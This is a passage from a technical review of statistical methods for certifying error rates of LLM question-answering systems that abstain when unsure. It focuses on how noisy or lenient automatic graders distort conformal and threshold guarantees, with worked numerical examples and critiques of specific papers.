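The judge rejected 9 of 181 correct answers, so $m$ is about 5%, and it accepted 2 of 19 wrong ones, so $a$ is about 10.5%. The corrected risk is 9.5%, just below the target.

That figure is an estimate, and a guarantee requires an upper bound. The true risk is highest when the measured risk and $a$ are at the top of their plausible ranges and $m$ is at the bottom. With 95% binomial bounds, the measured risk could be as high as 14.9%, $a$ as high as 29.6%, and $m$ as low as 2.6%. These values together bound the true risk at 18.1%. Each of the three bounds can fail 5% of the time, so the combined bound holds with probability at least 85%.

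At the same 85% confidence, the 200 hand grades alone give a bound of about 12%. Adding the judge's labels weakened the guarantee, mostly because 19 wrong answers are too few to estimate $a$ precisely. The correction also magnifies sampling error when $1-a-m$ is small. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues' data, the BERTScore grader missed 20% of the correct answers and accepted 52% of the wrong ones, so the correction would multiply any error in the measured risk by about 3.6.

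The two rates must also be estimated from answers above the threshold. Suppose a grader marks 10% of all correct answers wrong but only 5% of those above the threshold, and never accepts a wrong answer. If the measured risk above the threshold is 12%, the true risk is 7.4%. Using the overall 10% rate instead gives 2.2%, which is plausible enough for the error to go unnoticed. The rates can change with the threshold, so each candidate threshold needs its own estimates.

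### Noise-corrected conformal thresholds

A similar correction exists for conformal prediction, the related method that returns a set of possible labels. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, start with a simple kind of noise. With probability $\eta$, a label drawn at random from the $k$ classes replaces the true one. For a cut-off $q$, let $F^n(q)$ be the share of prediction sets that contain the noisy label. Let $F^r(q)$ be the share that would contain a random label, which is the average set size divided by $k$. The share that contain the true label is then

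$$F^c(q) = \frac{F^n(q) - \eta F^r(q)}{1-\eta}.$$

With 100 classes, 20% noise and an average of five labels per set, if a cut-off produces sets that contain the noisy label 73% of the time, those sets contain the true label 90% of the time. A developer who ignored the noise would loosen the cut-off until the sets contained 90% of the noisy labels, making the sets far larger than necessary.

To turn this estimate into a guarantee, Penso and colleagues add a safety margin for $n$ calibration examples:

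$$\Delta = \frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 examples, 20% noise and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so a developer who wants 90% coverage must aim for 93.1%. The margin does not grow with the number of classes, unlike the one Sesia and colleagues derived. In tests on images, the margin was too cautious, since the cut-off reached the intended coverage without it.

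Two assumptions make the method hard to apply to graded answers. The first is that $\eta$ is known, which is realistic when someone adds noise deliberately to protect privacy. Otherwise the developer has to estimate $\eta$, and the margin does not cover errors in that estimate. The second is that, given the true label, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the input. Exact match breaks this assumption because it rejects correct answers written as full sentences more often than correct short answers.

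Penso and colleagues extend the correction to other kinds of noise by inverting a table of error rates. For right-or-wrong labels, the table depends only on $m$ and $a$, and it can be inverted unless $a + m = 1$. In that case, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its labels carry no information.

### The semi-supervised method of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues avoid dividing by $1-a-m$ by using the rearranged identity mentioned earlier:

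$$r = P(\text{labelled wrong}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted}) - P(\text{correct but rejected}).$$

Each term is a share of all the answers above the threshold. In the example, the estimated risk is again 9.5%, from 13% + 1% (2 of 200) − 4.5% (9 of 200). The 95% bounds on these terms are 14.9%, 3.1% and 2.4%, so the true risk is at most 15.6%. This improves on 18.1% because the judge's two false acceptances are now a share of 200 answers instead of 19.

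The algorithm applies this identity at every candidate threshold $\tau$:

1. Collect the answers above $\tau$, some with human labels and most without. The entailment model gives each one a score, which is low if the answer contradicts the reference.
2. Choose an allowance $\beta$ for wrong answers that the entailment model accepts. On the human-labelled answers, find the lowest cut-off on the entailment score at which the upper bound on their share is at most $\beta$.
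3. Use that cut-off to label the remaining answers, and compute an upper bound on the share labelled wrong.
4. On the human-labelled answers, compute a lower bound on the share that are correct but fall below the cut-off.
5. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, then subtract the result of step 4. Repeat for five values of $\beta$ and keep the smallest total.
6. Average this total with the ordinary bound from the human-labelled answers, weighting each by its share of the answers above $\tau$.
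7. If the average is within the target risk, try a lower threshold. If it is above the target, try a higher one.

The score accepts neutral pairs, those with neither entailment nor contradiction, so "Draco Malfoy is played by an English actor" can score as high as "Tom Felton". The guarantee still holds despite such replies because human labels show how many wrong answers pass, and the algorithm adjusts by raising the cut-off or allowing a larger $\beta$. Either change loosens the bound, so the system abstains more.

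The total failure probability of 0.02 must also be split among many bounds. The full version tries each confidence score alone and then both together, with about 14 search steps for each single score and five values of $\beta$ at each step. If the split follows the pseudocode, each bound on the entailment model's errors gets a failure probability of roughly 0.00001, with even less for the combined search.

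The proof also has a gap. It treats the entailment cut-off as fixed when bounding the correct answers below it, but the algorithm chose that cut-off using the same human-labelled answers. Splitting those answers into two sets would close the gap. With thousands of labels and a single cut-off, the effect is probably small.

The table shows coverage on Natural Questions with a 25% target. The semi-supervised runs used 75% of the human labels plus 10,000 unlabelled questions.

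| Calibration method | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| All human labels, agreement score | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| All human labels, average of two scores | 75.4% | 29.6% |
| Semi-supervised, agreement score | 77.7% | 32.0% |
| Semi-supervised, algorithm chooses the scores | 73.3% | 31.7% |

Lee and colleagues compare the last row with the second and conclude that fewer labels give similar coverage. But the score in the second row averages in answer probability, which was the weaker score for both models. A developer with all the labels would use agreement, and compared with that, the semi-supervised method's coverage is 8 to 13 percentage points lower.

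The semi-supervised search found certified thresholds for both models, which exact match could not do with either score. But it failed on both models when it used answer probability alone, even though human labels had supported a threshold. It also reduces hand-grading only modestly, since 75% of the labels is still about 2,800 answers for GPT-3.5 and 4,400 for Alpaca. Coverage rose with the number of unlabelled questions, so the method is most attractive when questions are plentiful and the entailment model's labels rarely differ from human ones.

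### False certificates from lenient graders

Without a hand-graded sample, a developer cannot tell how many wrong answers a grader accepts. In the earlier example with five confidence bands, a model answers 1,000 calibration questions and gets 14% wrong. With correct labels and a 10% error target, the system has to abstain on the least confident band. Now suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. It counts about 70 errors among the 1,000 answers. The binomial bound allows up to 80 at $\delta$ = 0.02, so the lowest threshold usually passes and the system answers everything. The developer then has a certificate, at 98% confidence, that no more than 10% of the answers are wrong, when the true rate is about 14%.

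If the same grader scored a test set, it would report an error rate of about 7%. A larger calibration set makes the false certificate more likely. With 10,000 questions, the grader would count about 700 errors while the bound allows about 940, so the threshold would pass almost every time. Hand-grading 100 of the answers would find about 14 errors, enough to raise doubts.

Errors in Dong and Shinnou's similarity grader could hide a true error rate above the target. With a 20% target error rate on TriviaQA, all seven of their models could answer every question, including Vicuna-7B, whose measured error rate was 16.9%. If the grader accepted half of Vicuna's wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, the true rate would be about 34%. They do not report the grader's error rates, so the true rate is unknown.

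### What recent threshold methods certify

Most threshold methods published in 2025 and 2026 let the user define a correct answer. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, the guarantee therefore applies to correctness as defined by whatever rule produced the labels.

The problem also arises when the system being calibrated is a grader. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates a language-model judge that grades answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, it abstains. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 20% target, about 45% of the TriviaQA verdicts needed no search.

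An error here is a verdict that disagrees with the "true" label, which in the experiments comes from exact match, word-overlap F1 or another language model. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct and exact match marks a quarter of those wrong. A judge that is always right would disagree with exact match on 15% of the answers, so it would miss a 10% error target if it never abstained.

| Method | What counts as correct | Form of the guarantee |
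|---|---|---|
| *COIN* | Sentence similarity above 0.7 by default | Holds with probability $1-\delta$ over calibration sets |
| *LEC* | Any rule the user supplies | Intended to hold on average over calibration sets |
| Dong and Shinnou, confidence-interval calibration | TriviaQA: similarity cut-off of 0.6. CommonsenseQA: chosen option | Holds with probability $1-\delta$ for a list of thresholds fixed in advance |
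| Lin and Dong | CoQA: F1 of at least 0.5. MedMCQA: chosen option | Holds on average as the calibration set grows without limit |
| *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* | Any right-or-wrong label | Holds on average, after a separate check that fails with probability at most $\delta$ |
| Badshah and colleagues, abstaining judge | Verdict agrees with exact match, F1 or another model | Holds with probability $1-\delta$ for thresholds fixed in advance |

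For multiple-choice questions, checking the chosen option is reliable, so these guarantees are nearly guarantees about whether answers are true. For free-form answers, correctness is estimated from similarity, word overlap or another model's rating, and the guarantees apply only to those estimates. Lin and Dong require the correctness rule to be fixed before calibration, which prevents a developer from later picking a rule that makes the results look better, but a rule fixed in advance can still misjudge answers.

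Some of the guarantees also have statistical weaknesses. Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides $\delta$ among the candidate thresholds, but their pseudocode uses the full $\delta$ for every candidate and continues after a failure, so the theorem does not cover the procedure in the pseudocode. Badshah and colleagues also search many pairs of thresholds at the full $\delta$, but they report a corrected version as well.

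*LEC* accepts the most permissive threshold at which a running total of rewards and penalties is low enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* gives an exact counterexample with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, in which this rule has an average risk of 20.8%. A lenient grader can cause a much larger excess. If it accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a measured risk of 20% means a true risk of 25%.

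The proposed repair first uses separate labelled data to find an "anchor", a strict threshold whose risk is below the target by a known margin. It then uses the final calibration set to relax the threshold, but only as far as the margin permits. The margin is the share of questions answered at the anchor, multiplied by the gap between the target and the anchor's error rate.

This margin shrinks when the grader rejects correct answers. If an anchor answers 40% of the questions with a true risk of 10% and the target is 20%, the margin is 0.04. A grader that rejects 5% of correct answers raises the measured risk to 14.5% and cuts the margin to 0.022. In the paper's tests at a 20% target, Qwen2.5-32B had a median margin of 0.08 on CommonsenseQA, where relaxing the threshold raised coverage by 10 points, and under 0.02 on TriviaQA, where it raised coverage by less than 2 points. An older approach,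 which tests thresholds directly, answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons.

When a guarantee holds only on average, the risk can also exceed the target on individual splits. With a 15% target on CoQA, test risk, measured by the same F1 rule, exceeded the target in 25.5% of Lin and Dong's splits under *LEC*, 12.5% under their own method and 2.5% under the binomial bound.

### Learning from users' feedback

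The online method of Lee, Jung and Park learns its threshold from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of reference answers. It starts with a grid of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it draws one at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It penalises abstentions, but less than wrong answers.

The algorithm can use one click to update many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence score of 0.7 and the user clicks thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same mistake, so the algorithm updates all of them. If the system abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain. This lets the algorithm learn much faster than a standard method that updates only the threshold it drew.

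As long as the system keeps answering, the share of bad feedback among its answers is guaranteed to approach the target or fall below it, even if the questions do not come from a fixed distribution. This can take many questions. For a 5% target, 30,000 questions and $\delta$ = 0.05, the formula gives a ceiling of about 12.5% if the system answers everything and 19% if it answers half. Observed rates were usually closer to the target. In a simulated dialogue with a 10% target, the rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. In a harder stream, with 80% of the questions from Natural Questions, GPT-5.4's rate was still 13.8% after 60,000 questions.

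Users' mistakes affect the threshold in the same way as any other grader's. If users reject 2% of correct answers and approve 40% of wrong ones, a system that just meets a 10% risk target on their feedback has a true risk of nearly 14%. Users may well approve many wrong answers, because people often ask questions whose answers they don't know. The main experiments do not test this, because the small language model that played the user saw the reference answer, which a real user lacks, along with the question and the reply. The simulated user also responded to every answer, while many real users never give feedback.

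### Guarantees for long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so labelling the whole answer right or wrong discards useful information. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into separate claims and delete those with low confidence scores. The goal is a chosen probability, such as 90%, that all the remaining claims are correct.

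Calibrating the cut-off requires labeling each claim in a set of answers as true or false and recording the highest score among each answer's false claims. Suppose an answer has four claims scored 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Its recorded value is 0.7, because deleting every claim at or below 0.7 leaves only true ones. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% goal, the cut-off is the 90th smallest recorded value. In a new answer, only claims that score above the cut-off remain.

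Lee and colleagues point out that labelling every claim is expensive. An automatic grader is an appealing alternative, but even a small error rate adds up over a long answer. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of having at least one rejected. The recorded value is then the score of a true claim, which may be high, so the cut-off rises and removes much of what the model got right. Atabuzzaman and colleagues saw a similar effect in their test with flipped claim labels.

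Lenient grading invalidates the guarantee. Suppose 30% of answers contain a false claim with a high score, and the grader misses it in three-quarters of them. During calibration, the grader flags such a claim in only 7.5% of answers, which is within the 10% allowance, so the cut-off can stay below these scores. About 30% of the edited answers would still contain a false claim.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns several whole answers. It samples answers one at a time, discards any that seem poor or too similar to one already kept, and stops when the set seems good enough. Calibration sets the limits for these rules so that, with a chosen probability, the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

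The user chooses the test for whether an answer is acceptable, and exact match would work poorly with the similarity rule. If the set already contains "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton", the rule may discard a later answer that matches the reference word for word because it is too similar. Exact match would then count the set as a failure, and calibration would require more samples and larger sets even though the first answer was right.

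The guarantee also applies only to the set as a whole. A set of five answers can satisfy it even if four are wrong, and someone still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues warn that this choice can introduce its own bias, so they prefer a system that gives one answer or abstains.
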